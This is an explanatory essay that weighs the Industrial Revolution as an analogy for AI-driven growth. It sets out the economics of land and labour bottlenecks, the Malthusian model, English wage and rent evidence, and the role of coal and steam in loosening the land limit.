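# The Industrial Revolution as a precedent for economic growth driven by advanced AI

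## The argument by analogy and the terms it uses

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's shift to sustained economic growth between about 1760 and 1870. Coal-burning steam engines took over work that water, wind, animals and people had done, and production moved into factories and towns. Population and income per head rose together, which was more novel than the speed of growth. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry (2022) estimates that income per head grew 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870, enough to slightly more than double over those 170 years. Income per head had grown a little faster after the Black Death than it did in the early nineteenth century, but only because so many people had died and the survivors had more land each.

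Some economists now treat this shift as a precedent for advanced AI. They argue that the fixed supply of land limited growth before industrialisation, that the supply of human labour limits it today, and that AI could remove the second limit as industrialisation removed the first. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has made this argument most explicitly. In a short version of it in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) writes that AI systems and robots could make labour reproducible, meaning that people could build more of it as they now build machines. Such AI would do nearly all paid work at a competitive cost. Authors often call its cognitive part artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

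Everything here hangs on what it means for an input to "limit" growth, and economists have fairly precise terms for that.

### The terms, on one farm

A hypothetical farm with 100 acres and four workers harvests 1,000 bushels of wheat a year. Land and labour are its *factors of production*, the basic inputs used to produce output. A real farm also has capital, such as ploughs and barns, but two inputs are enough to begin with.

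The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. Suppose a fifth worker would raise the harvest from 1,000 bushels to 1,118, and a sixth would raise it to 1,225. The fifth worker's marginal product is 118 bushels and the sixth's is 107. The marginal product falls because each added worker has less land to work with.

*Output elasticity* expresses the same thing in percentages. It is the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1 percent. The harvests above follow the formula 50 × √(acres × workers), in which labour has an output elasticity of 0.5, so 1 percent more labour brings half a percent more wheat.

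A *factor share* is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of an input. If farmers compete for workers and for land, each input earns its marginal product. For a small change around four workers, the marginal products are 125 bushels per worker and 5 bushels per acre, so the workers receive 500 bushels in wages and the landowner receives 500 in rent. Labour's share, one half, equals its output elasticity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, relies on this equality when it measures productivity, and states that it assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). Historians cannot observe the output elasticity of land in 1700, but they can use the equality to estimate it from surviving records of rents. Such estimates are misleading where landlords or employers had the power to set prices.

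*Total factor productivity* is the part of output growth that growth in the measured inputs does not explain. If the farm uses 4 percent more labour on the same land and harvests 3 percent more wheat, labour accounts for 2 points (half of 4) and total factor productivity for the remaining 1. That remainder can reflect better management or gains from larger scale as well as a better crop rotation, so the measure is a poor synonym for "technology".

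The AI argument depends mostly on the last term, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces another. On a farm, it is the percentage by which a cost-conscious farmer raises the number of workers per acre when labour becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to land. When the elasticity is zero, the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) uses the example of bicycle frames and wheels. On the farm, a second plough adds nothing without a second ploughman. At the other extreme, where the elasticity is infinite, the farmer buys only the cheaper input.

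The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution between land and labour of 1. Each case in the table starts with the same farm, where four workers on 100 acres produce 1,000 bushels and half the harvest is paid as rent. The workforce then rises to sixteen on the same land. Only the elasticity differs between cases.

| Elasticity of substitution | Harvest (bushels) | Land's share | Wage per worker (bushels) | Most that extra workers alone could ever bring |
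|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 80% | 20 | 2,000 bushels |
| 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 62.5 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 2,250 | 33% | 94 | no ceiling |

### What counts as a bottleneck

With an elasticity of 0.5, the farm could never harvest more than 2,000 bushels, however many workers it hired. Land is then a bottleneck in the strict sense, meaning an input that is so hard to expand and replace that its scarcity caps total output however much the other inputs grow. Landowners also collect a rising share of income. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the harvest has no cap, but doubling it takes four times the workers.

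In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo uses a wider definition. He calls a type of work a bottleneck if unbounded growth in output requires unbounded growth in either the quantity of that work or its marginal product. Other work is "supplementary", meaning that the economy can keep growing while the quantity of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. He suggests that energy production and logistics are likely bottlenecks, and that arts and crafts or hospitality are likely supplementary. Land on the farm is a bottleneck by this definition at all three elasticities in the table. At 0.5, the harvest cannot grow without bound unless the acreage does. At 1 and 2, extra workers alone can raise the harvest without bound, but rent per acre then rises without bound too. So two economists can agree that labour is a bottleneck while one means that a fixed supply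 of it caps output and the other means that it keeps getting more expensive as the economy grows.

An input can be expensive without being a bottleneck in either sense. Iron for ploughshares may be expensive, but if the smith can supply any amount at that price, it raises the farmer's costs without capping the harvest. Korinek (2024) makes the same point in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* about an Nvidia chip that cost around $60,000 when he wrote. Factories can make more of these chips, and he expected the same computing power to become much cheaper within a few years. A scarce input need not be a bottleneck either. The farm may have one small hay meadow that cannot be enlarged, but if its horses do as well on oats, the meadow does not limit what the farm can produce.

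### Korinek's three ages

Korinek expresses the history as three production functions, which are formulas for calculating output Y from inputs. A stands for the level of technology, T for land, L for human labour, K for capital, and M for machines that do people's work, namely AI computing power and robots. F is whatever rule combines the inputs.

| Age | Production function | Fixed input | Reproducible input |
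|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Y = A F(T, L) | land | labour |
| Industrial | Y = A F(K, L) | labour | capital |
| AGI | Y = A F(K, L + M) | none | capital and machines |

In a Malthusian economy, technology barely improves and labour is the input that grows. When incomes rise, the population grows, and each additional worker on the same land produces less, until a worker's marginal product is just enough to live on. In the industrial age, technology improves steadily and people reinvest output in capital. The number of workers grows so slowly by comparison that economists usually take it as given, and Korinek attributes the roughly twentyfold rise in living standards in rich countries to the resulting scarcity of labour.

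The AI claim depends on the plus sign in the third formula, which makes a machine a perfect substitute for a worker, so a robot field hand counts as one more hand. If the robot costs the equivalent of 60 bushels a year, no farmer will pay a person more than 60 for the same work. Since people can build both K and M out of output, the only fixed input left is the human workforce, and machines can replace it. Korinek concludes that growth speeds up and that wages eventually fall, though other models of full automation, including some in his own later work, allow wages to rise.

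Land appears in the Malthusian formula but not in the industrial one, and the algebra does not explain why, so the explanation has to come from history. The role of labour also changes twice. Industrialisation turned workers from the input that multiplies into the scarce one, and AI would reverse that change. In this analogy, today's wage earner is in the position of the landowner of 1760, who held the scarce input, rather than that of the labourer.

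### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Before industrialisation, land was the bottleneck.
2. Industrialisation released the economy from that bottleneck, and the release caused much of the acceleration in growth.
3. Labour is the bottleneck now.
4. AI can make labour reproducible.

Proponents draw two conclusions: that growth will accelerate on a comparable scale, and that societies face a long and painful adjustment.

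Premise 1 is false if the old economy could keep growing on a fixed stock of land, either because more land would have added little to output or because other inputs could readily replace it. Broadberry's figures are some evidence against the premise. England was significantly richer on the eve of industrialisation than in 1086, and its living standards were already holding steady as its population grew. The fixed supply of land seems to have slowed growth rather than stopped it, and people were finding ways around the limit.

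Premise 2 is a claim about causes, so it could be false even if land was the bottleneck. Land might have lost its importance as a by-product of growth that had other sources. The evidence for the premise comes largely from rents. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on a model by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson and points out that British population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed close to flat. If land had remained as hard to replace as before, rents should have soared. On the farm with an elasticity of 0.5, quadrupling the workforce raises rent from 5 bushels an acre to nearly 13. Flat rents are good evidence that land came to matter less, but weaker evidence that this is why growth took off. The post also mentions that the Neolithic Revolution, the adoption of farming, raised productivity by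 as much but left land as important as ever, so productivity can leap without the release of a bottleneck.

Premise 3 is false if capital can already replace labour easily, or if some other input limits growth first. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, take the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be at most 1 today. That supports the premise, but if the elasticity were exactly 1, labour would slow growth without capping it.

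Premise 4 combines several claims and fails if any of them is false. To get the same result, Restrepo has to assume that computers become able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power then grows without limit. He also notes that people may keep doing some tasks that machines can do, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Korinek has to assume that capable robots follow soon after AGI. He lists reasons why demand for human labour might persist anyway, including laws that require a human judge or doctor, knowledge that nobody has written down, and parents' preference for human childcare, but he expects many of them to fade. The LessWrong post raises a difficulty specific to the analogy, which is that labour has far more varied uses than farmland had, so a substitute could fall short in more of them.

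Even if all four premises are granted, they do not establish the conclusions. A comparable acceleration also requires that no other fixed input soon replaces labour as the limit on growth. The AGI formula leaves out land, energy and raw materials, which Korinek counts among the inputs that may stay scarce. Trammell and Korinek accept that a fixed input which machines cannot easily replace would eventually halt growth even under full automation. The premises give even less support for a long, painful adjustment. Korinek argues that replacing labour disrupts much more than production because labour is also most people's main source of income and the main use of their time. That is a reason to expect pain, but not to expect it to last sixty years rather than six. The only support for a long adjustment is the British record of wages and legislation.

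### What a single case can establish

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard form of an argument by analogy: one thing resembles another in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, and therefore the second has that feature too, or one like it. Such an argument can make its conclusion plausible but never certain. "Plausible" can mean either that the conclusion has gained some probability or only that it deserves investigation.

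Adding more similarities does little to strengthen an argument by analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they were inhabited too, but none of these similarities had any known connection with life. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore proposes two tests. In the known case, the shared features must be clearly linked to the feature being inferred, and the new case must not differ in a critical way that would break that link. In the argument about AI, premise 2 provides the link. If releasing land did not cause the acceleration, then even a close likeness between land and labour implies nothing about growth. Looking for a critical difference means looking for flaws in premises 3 and 4.

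Generalising from one instance can be legitimate, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends it for a careful experiment in which the investigator controls the materials and has secure background knowledge. Britain after 1760 did not meet these conditions, since coal, empire, science, wages and law all changed within a few generations. The countries that industrialised later were partly copying, so they are not fully independent cases. The Industrial Revolution does show that an economy's long-run growth rate can rise and stay higher. Trammell and Korinek claim about this much when they write that "we have no reason to insist that it cannot accelerate again." But a single observation cannot be used to estimate the probability of a repeat or a range for its size.

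The encyclopedia also notes a general problem with analogies. Anyone who has a reliable general rule can apply it directly and does not need the earlier case. Growth theory comes close to supplying such a rule, since in its models faster growth follows from premises 3 and 4 without reference to Britain. The history can still be used in two ways. It can test whether economies behave as the models imply when a limiting input stops limiting, and it provides evidence on matters the simple formulas omit, such as how many decades the change took and who bore the burden.

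## How far land limited growth in England before and after 1760

Economists model the Malthusian economy, which Thomas Malthus described in 1798, with two equations. One links wages to the number of workers, and the other links population growth to income. The first includes the output elasticity of land, α, which measures how strongly land limits the economy. Premise 1 requires that α was large before industrialisation, and premise 2 that it fell afterwards.

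### The Malthusian model

In the simplest version, output Y depends on productivity A, a fixed stock of land Z, and labour L:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

The hypothetical 100-acre farm is the case where α is 0.5. If each worker earns the marginal product of labour, the wage is

W = (1−α) × A × (Z/L)^α

so it depends on the amount of land per worker. When the farm goes from four workers to eight, the wage falls from 125 bushels to 88. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

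w = φ + a − αl

The lower-case letters are the logarithms of the wage, productivity and labour, and φ is a constant that includes the stock of land. For small changes, 1 percent more workers lowers the wage by α percent, and 1 percent more productivity raises it by 1 percent. On a graph of wages against workers (both in logarithms), the equation is a straight line that slopes down. Adding workers moves the economy along the line, and higher productivity shifts the line up.

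The second equation describes the population:

population growth = ω + γ × income + shocks

Income here is the logarithm of earnings in the previous decade, ω is a constant, and the shocks include plagues. The number γ measures how strongly births and deaths respond to income.

Suppose a better plough raises productivity by 10 percent, once. Wages rise by 10 percent and the population starts to grow, which lowers wages until they return to their old level and population growth stops. With α at 0.5, the same land then supports 21 percent more people. If α were only 0.1, the population would have to grow by about 160 percent to bring wages back to their old level. A small α therefore means that land hardly limits the economy, even though the amount of land is just as fixed.

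### Measuring α with the Black Death

Wages and population affect each other, so a graph of the two in ordinary decades does not show how much the number of workers affects wages. Measuring that effect requires an event that changes the number of workers for reasons unrelated to wages. The plague that reached England in 1348 is close to such an event.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates how much wages in England rose when the population fell, using ten-year averages from 1250 to 1860. The wages are those of unskilled building workers, whose labour was more voluntary than that of villeins, the peasants bound to a lord's manor. The population figures come from published estimates from 1540 onwards and from village and manor records for earlier years. The paper compares the 1340s with the 1360s and skips the 1350s, because the Statute of Labourers of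 1351 tried to hold wages at their level before the plague. The estimated slope is 0.70, meaning that a 1 percent fall in population raises wages by about 0.7 percent, other things equal. The paper estimates that the Black Death reduced the population by 32 percent, which at that slope raises wages by about 31 percent.

The following centuries fit the same line between population and wages fairly well. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose sharply. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, the line would have shifted and the economy could not have returned to the same point. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which is inconsistent with the old line.

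The full model adds capital, with output elasticity β. More workers make tools and buildings more productive, so people invest in more of them, which reduces the fall in wages. If the return on capital stays the same, the slope becomes α/(1−β). With β estimated at 0.23, a slope of 0.70 gives an α of 0.54.

This last step relies on the formula for output, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is exactly 1. With any other elasticity, the slope is not the output elasticity of land. In the version without capital, land's output elasticity equals the slope times the elasticity of substitution, so the elasticity of 0.66 that Bouscasse and colleagues take from other research gives 0.46 rather than 0.70. The same relation implies that the elasticity of substitution could be as high as 1 only if landowners in that simple economy received 70 percent of all income.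 If they received less, the elasticity was below 1 and land was a bottleneck in the strict sense, meaning that more labour alone could raise output only up to a limit. A lower estimate of land's share therefore does not by itself weaken premise 1.

### Why flat rents after 1760 matter

Bouscasse and colleagues let α and β change from decade to decade from 1760, when systematic data on land rents and the capital stock become available. They need these data because evidence from the Black Death can't be used to estimate what happened to α four centuries later.

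If land and labour both earn their marginal products, the ratio of total rent to total wages equals land's output elasticity, α, divided by labour's, 1−α−β, where β is capital's. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860 and real wages also rose, so total wages grew enormously. Rents rose only modestly, so the ratio must have fallen. It is estimated to have dropped from about 2.3 in 1760 to 0.8 in 1860, as α fell from 0.54 to 0.29, β rose from 0.23 to 0.35, and labour's elasticity rose from 0.23 to 0.36. The main explanation given for the fall in α is coal-fired steam power, which needed little land.

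The rent data are an index without a meaningful level, so they determine only how far α fell. The starting value of 0.54 still comes from evidence on the Black Death.

If the population doubles while productivity and the return on capital stay fixed, wages are multiplied by 2^(−α/(1−β)). They fall by about 38 percent with the values for 1760 and by about 27 percent with those for 1860. By this measure, land limited England much less in 1860 than a century earlier, but it was still a significant limit.

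The difference matters more when the population is growing fast. England's population grew by 10.4 percent per decade between 1740 and 1860. To keep wages level, productivity would have had to grow by about 5.3 percent per decade with α at 0.54, but only 2.9 percent with α at 0.29.

### How much of the acceleration came from land

Given α and β, productivity is what remains, and here it includes the effects of institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation. Bouscasse and colleagues allow its average growth rate to change twice, once in 1810 and once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800. The most probable date for the earlier change is 1600.

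| Productivity growth per decade | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only, α constant | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital, α and β constant | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, α and β changing after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The last row is their preferred estimate. The 16 percent in the row above it comes from holding α at its old value. If land had stayed that important, population growth should have lowered wages sharply. Wages rose instead, so the model could fit the data only with a huge increase in productivity. When α is allowed to fall, most of that increase is no longer needed.

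This is the best quantitative support for premise 2, but some of it is a matter of labelling. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the falling importance of land can be called an increase in productivity or a structural change, depending on how detailed the model is. Moving 11 percentage points from one heading to the other shows that the acceleration looks much more like the loosening of a particular constraint than a general improvement in the use of all inputs, but it does not show what caused the change.

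Productivity growth still more than doubled after 1810 in the preferred version, although the 95 percent ranges are wide, at 1 to 4 percent for the earlier period and 3 to 8 percent for the later one. In an essay on an earlier draft, Steinsson gave 3 percent per decade after 1600 and 4 percent between 1760 and 1860, and called the acceleration in productivity minimal. That description no longer fits the published estimates. The start date of 1600 is also uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1680 is 73 percent. An earlier start would count against theories that credit the political settlement of 1688.

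### A loose trap

In Korinek's account of the Malthusian age, population grows until a worker produces just enough to live on. The English evidence gives this little support. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. By their estimates, the population took either 115 or 356 years to recover half of its losses from a plague, depending on how many days people worked. The 356-year estimate assumes that people worked the same number of days each year throughout, while the 115-year estimate uses evidence that they worked fewer days after the Black Death and more from the seventeenth century on. Two earlier studies that they cite found 107 and 431 years. The estimated effect of income on population growth is so imprecise in the constant-days version that it is compatible with no effect.

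With such a weak response, wages could stay well above subsistence for centuries. In the model, steady productivity growth at rate μ raises the log of the long-run wage by μ/(αγ). In the version with changing days of work, where α is 0.49 before industrialisation, growth of 3 percent per decade eventually doubles the wage and growth of 6 percent quadruples it. This could explain long periods of prosperity such as the Dutch golden age, which historians have often cited as evidence against Malthus.

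Land could still have limited growth even though the Malthusian trap was loose. The trap was loose because population responded weakly to income (a low γ), while α measures the land limit. If England had a high α and a low γ, extra people would have reduced wages sharply, but higher wages would have raised the population only slowly. The comparison with AI depends on α, because the argument requires a scarce input that held back output, not a population kept at subsistence. Broadberry's finding that England was much richer in 1700 than in 1086 therefore counts against the strict Malthusian picture more than against premise 1.

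### Were workers paid their marginal product?

Both the slope estimated from the Black Death and the use of rents assume competitive markets. Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, calls this a very strong assumption for an economy with copyholders (tenants who held land by the custom of the manor), open fields and commons. He cites women's wages after the Black Death as evidence against it.

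Bouscasse and colleagues reply in the published article that a constant gap between wages and marginal products would change only φ, and that a slowly narrowing gap would look like a little extra productivity growth. That is correct, but a sudden change in the gap during the plague, when the slope is measured, would be a bigger problem. Serfdom collapsed after the Black Death as landlords competed for scarce workers. If workers gained bargaining power in those years, wages rose by more than marginal products did, and the estimated slope of 0.70 is too steep. But wages had fallen back to their old level by 1630, once the population had recovered, even though serfdom had not returned. Bouscasse and colleagues also estimate the slope from the whole period instead of from the plague alone, and get a very similar productivity series.

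### Rival measures of productivity

The most comprehensive earlier productivity series, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, is very different and shows England no more productive in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. *Microbes and Markets* (Clark 2016) finds that the economy became surprisingly more efficient after the Black Death and lost the gain when the population grew back in the sixteenth century. If so, part of the wage rise after 1348 came from efficiency rather than from the extra land per survivor, and α was smaller than 0.54.

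Clark averages the changes in wages, rents and returns on capital, so his results depend heavily on medieval rents. Losing half the workers should lower rents if the amount of land is fixed. In Clark's 2010 series, rents fall by 32 percent between 1250 and 1500, but in his 2016 series they rise by 45 percent. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that rents before about 1650 are hard to measure because relations between feudal landlords and tenants were complicated. They also found an error in the 2010 series that created a false drop of about 22 percent between 1540 and 1550, which Clark later corrected, and they point out that Clark assumes 300 working days a year throughout. They estimate that productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, and cite a separate estimate by Robert Allen of a 162 percent rise in agriculture alone.

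Their criticisms make Clark's flat series hard to believe, but they do not establish the medieval value of α. A rent series that reversed direction between two versions is poor evidence against their model. However, they infer rents before 1760 from the model itself, so nobody has tested the model's most direct prediction about land against reliable medieval data.

The national income estimates of Broadberry and co-authors show slow growth in income per head from 1270 onwards, though the gains after the Black Death could have occurred without productivity growth. In *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870*, Broadberry and de Pleijt (2021) derive productivity from those estimates by subtracting the growth of labour and fixed capital. They find that productivity growth was roughly zero between the 1450s and the 1640s, then 0.67 percent a year until the 1690s, 0.26 percent until the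 1830s and 0.43 percent until the 1860s. The roughly zero growth before the 1640s agrees with the Malthusian estimates, but the later timing does not, because so much of the rise falls in the second half of the seventeenth century.

Their last two figures, equivalent to about 2.6 and 4.4 percent per decade, are close to the 2 and 5 percent in the Malthusian model. Crafts (2019) also concludes, from revised data, that productivity grew much more slowly during the Industrial Revolution than economists believed forty years earlier. But the resemblance between the two sets of figures is largely a coincidence, because Broadberry and de Pleijt do not count land as an input, which amounts to setting α at zero in every century. Applying the Malthusian model's elasticities to their growth rates for the 1830s to the 1860s gives productivity growth of about 0.9 percent a year with the values for 1860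 and 1.4 percent with those for 1760. The size of the productivity acceleration therefore depends heavily on the weight given to land, which the growth accounts cannot provide.

### When α fell, and whose land mattered

Bouscasse and colleagues assume that α was constant until 1770 because they have no capital data, and no rent series they trust, for earlier years. But coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700. If α had begun to fall by then, some of the 2 percent growth they find between 1600 and 1800 came from the loosening of the land limit, and that loosening began well before the acceleration it is supposed to explain.

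Asset prices suggest that 1760 may be too early a date for the fall in land's importance. Broadberry and de Pleijt estimate that land made up 50.7 percent of British national wealth in 1750 and 52.5 percent in 1800, valued at each year's prices. The share then fell to 37 percent in 1850 and 24.3 percent in 1870. Their figures imply that land prices rose about 2.5-fold between 1750 and 1800, while prices of buildings and equipment rose only 1.5-fold. Land prices then hardly changed from 1800 to 1870. Land's share of wealth is not the same as α, its output elasticity, because the share also moves with interest rates, and wartime inflation distorts the figures for 1800. Still, if land's relative price was rising, land had not yet become easy to do without. If most of the fall in α came after 1800, its timing fits the acceleration in growth better than the traditional date of 1760 does.

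Broadberry and de Pleijt connect the nineteenth-century fall with the opening of Britain to substantial food imports. Imported grain competes with English grain and holds down English rents, even if a loaf of bread takes as much land to produce as before. In the Malthusian model, this would appear as a fall in α. Part of the estimated drop from 0.54 to 0.29 may therefore reflect access to foreign land, and the English data on rents, wages and capital are not enough to separate that part from the effect of coal.

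## What coal and steam did to the land limit

Before people burned coal, nearly all the energy they used came from plants, and plants need land. Grain fed workers, hay and oats fed horses, and wood heated homes, kilns and furnaces. Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calls this an organic economy and argues that England escaped its limits by mining coal. His argument is the most detailed version of premise 2, the claim that industrialisation released the economy from the land bottleneck.

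### Why energy took up land

Plants store only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the sunlight that reaches them. Wrigley estimates that all the plants in the United Kingdom capture at most as much energy in a year as 20 to 80 million tons of coal contain. People and animals then use much of the energy in their food just to stay alive. A man needs about 1,500 kilocalories a day for this, so on a diet of 2,500 he has 1,000 left for work. A horse can do about six times as much farm work as a man, but its pasture and oats take up land that could have fed people.

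Producing heat also took land, so fuel competed with food, fodder, wool and leather for the same acres. An acre of woodland yields one or two tons of dry wood a year without being depleted, and two tons of dry wood give as much heat as one ton of coal. Making a ton of bar iron took about 30 tons of wood, so even if woodland had covered half of Britain, ironmasters could have made at most about 1.25 million tons of bar iron a year.

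Wrigley's figures for energy use in England and Wales show how coal ended this dependence on land. They are in petajoules a year, and one petajoule is roughly the heat from burning 30,000 tons of coal.

| Source of energy | 1560s | 1700s | 1750s | 1800s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Food and fodder | 36 | 60 | 63 | 76 | 118 |
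| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 231 | 517 | 1,835 |

(The dates in the table are decades, so "1700s" means 1700 to 1709.) The population grew about sixfold over the period. Energy from all sources other than coal grew only two and a half times, so the amount per person fell from about 18 gigajoules to 8. With coal included, energy per person rose from 20 gigajoules to 96.

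Wrigley converts coal into land by estimating how much woodland would have supplied the same heat each year. English coal output was equivalent to 2 or 3 million acres of woodland in 1700 and 11 million acres in 1800, more than a third of the country. At the same rate of about an acre per ton, replacing the 74 million tons that British miners dug each year in the 1850s would have required more land than the whole island has. These acreages do not show what would have happened without coal, because people with only wood to burn would have heated less and made less iron.

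### From heat to motion

For most of this period coal supplied only heat. By 1700 brewers, glassmakers, salt boilers and brickmakers had largely switched to it, but their carts and tools still depended on muscle. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned heat into motion, but it burned 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, roughly twenty times as much as James Watt's type of engine needed a century later. It was worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing and flooding stopped miners from going much below 150 feet. Pumping out the water let miners reach more coal, and engineers could improve the engines while they were in use there.

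Steam reached other industries slowly, which is one reason it contributed little to productivity at first. It supplied 35,000 of the 170,000 horsepower installed in Britain in 1800 and 165,000 of 350,000 in 1830. By 1870 it supplied about 2.1 million of 2.3 million.

Even with coal, much of the economy still depended on the land. The energy in food and fodder rose by more than half between the 1800s and the 1850s. Wool and leather were two of the four largest British industries in 1801, and their materials came mostly from British farms. England could support a growing industrial population partly because its farmers had become so productive. Between 1600 and 1800 the population doubled and the number of farm workers hardly changed, yet the country still grew most of its own food. Coal freed land from supplying fuel and allowed industries that needed little land to expand, but people still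 needed farmland for food.

### How slow progress can produce a fast switch

An economy can depend on land for centuries and then break away within a few generations without any sudden invention. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, show how with a model in which people can make the same good in two ways. Farms use land, labour and capital, while factories use only labour and capital. Productivity grows steadily in both. A factory's output is

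Y = A × K^θ × L^(1−θ)

where A is factory productivity, K is capital, L is labour and θ is the output elasticity of capital. Opening a factory pays only if

A > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital. The right-hand side is the cost of the labour and capital that would produce one unit of output if A were 1. As long as everyone farms, population growth absorbs every gain in productivity, so w and r stay constant and so does the right-hand side. If A keeps growing, however slowly, it must eventually pass that fixed threshold.

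The hypothetical farm illustrates the speed. Four workers on 100 acres earn 125 bushels each. Suppose a workshop needs no land or capital, and a worker there could at first make goods worth 50 bushels a year. Workshop methods improve by 0.5 percent a year, and farming does not improve. Once wages start to rise, the population grows by 1 percent a year.

| Year | Value of goods a workshop worker could make (bushels) | Wage (bushels) | Share of workers in workshops | Rent per acre (bushels) |
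|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 125 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 82 | 125 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 180 | 123 | 125 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 200 | 136 | 136 | 28% | 4.6 |
| 250 | 174 | 174 | 73% | 3.6 |

The workshop becomes worthwhile in year 184. Workers then leave the farm until the marginal farm worker produces as much as they could in a workshop, and workshops also absorb the growing population. Within 66 years, nearly three-quarters of the workforce is in workshops, although workshop methods never improve faster than 0.5 percent a year. Rents fall even though the number of workers almost doubles, a more extreme result than the flat rents in England after 1760.

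In year 180, an observer would have seen steady wages, normal rents and no workshops. Statistics on output and productivity would not have helped predict the change, because they cover only the methods in use. The observer would have needed to compare the cost of making goods in a workshop with the cost on the farm. For AI, the equivalent is to compare the cost of having a machine do a job with the wage, including for jobs that no firm yet finds worth automating.

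Coal already supplied well over half of the energy in England and Wales by 1776, when Adam Smith published The Wealth of Nations. Yet Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the time, all missed this change and thought that the fixed supply of land would bring growth to a halt.

That last fact is also a problem for the model, because Hansen and Prescott assume that the factory method improves at a steady rate while nobody uses it, whereas English coal technology improved visibly while people were using it. Wrigley mentions that in the three decades after 1660, more than two-fifths of English patents were for engines to drain mines or for ways to smelt metal with coal. An observer who looked at energy and patents instead of wages would have seen a century ahead that something was happening, though not how far it would go.

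The assumption that both methods make the same good matters more, since factories could not grow the grain for bread. Hansen and Prescott acknowledge that if the goods differ, the switch depends on what people want to buy as they grow richer. The switch is inevitable in their model only because it leaves out institutions that might block new methods. The model therefore explains how gradual progress could lead to a sudden change, but it cannot establish that coal was the cause.

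### Coalfields and the growth of cities

If coal mattered that much, places near coal should have grown faster once people had the machines to use it, and no faster before. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, tested this with the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900. They measured each city's distance to the nearest of 124 major coalfields and compared nearby cities with distant ones before and after coal-using technology spread. They controlled for differences between countries in each period, access to the sea, and how well the surrounding land suited crops such as potatoes.

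Mines may have opened near cities that already needed fuel, so Fernihough and O'Rourke also used distance to Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal and formed long before any city existed. By this method, closeness to coal made no difference to city size before 1750 but a large difference afterwards. The effect appeared later outside the United Kingdom, as we would expect if the technology spread from Britain.

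Fernihough and O'Rourke attribute about 60 percent of the growth of European city populations between 1750 and 1900 to coal-using technology. The evidence for the timing of the effect is much stronger than the evidence for this percentage. They measure closeness as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres to the nearest coalfield, and they remove the effect of coal by, in effect, moving every city 10,000 kilometres from the nearest coalfield. Choosing another number would have changed the percentage. The calculation also cannot separate new growth from growth that shifted to coalfield cities from other places. In the abstract of the published version (2021), they state only that cities closer to coalfields grew substantially faster after 1750.

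*Energy Transitions in the Long Run* (Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz, 2026) uses population data for English counties from 1086 to 1750 and relies on Henry VIII's closure of the monasteries, which changed how easily people could profit from the coal under monastic land. It estimates that the switch from wood to coal had raised the population density of the affected counties by roughly 28 percent by 1750. The two results are compatible, since cheap heat could support more people in a county before engines drew industry to its towns. Together they suggest that coal began to loosen the land limit well before the traditional start of the Industrial Revolution.

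### Could Britain have managed without coal?

The strongest case for doubt comes from *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, by Clark, whose productivity series shows little medieval or early modern progress, and the economist David Jacks. They estimate that productivity in coal mining grew by only 0.1 percent a year between the 1760s and the 1860s, against 3.1 percent in cotton textiles. Mining averaged 1.6 percent of national income. Without any productivity growth in mining, output in the 1860s would have been just 0.2 percent lower, whereas without the advances in textiles, output per person would have been at least 23 percent lower.

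This calculation measures progress inside the mines, but premise 2 is about using coal in place of land, which can matter a great deal even if mining never becomes more efficient. Another of Clark and Jacks's findings supports the premise. Landowners in the north-east charged only about 10 percent of the pithead price for the right to mine their coal. If they had expected cheap coal to run out, they would have held theirs back to sell later at a higher price. Clark and Jacks infer that miners could dig far more coal at little extra cost per ton. An input that can be expanded so cheaply is a good replacement for one whose supply is fixed, and its low price keeps its share of national income small.

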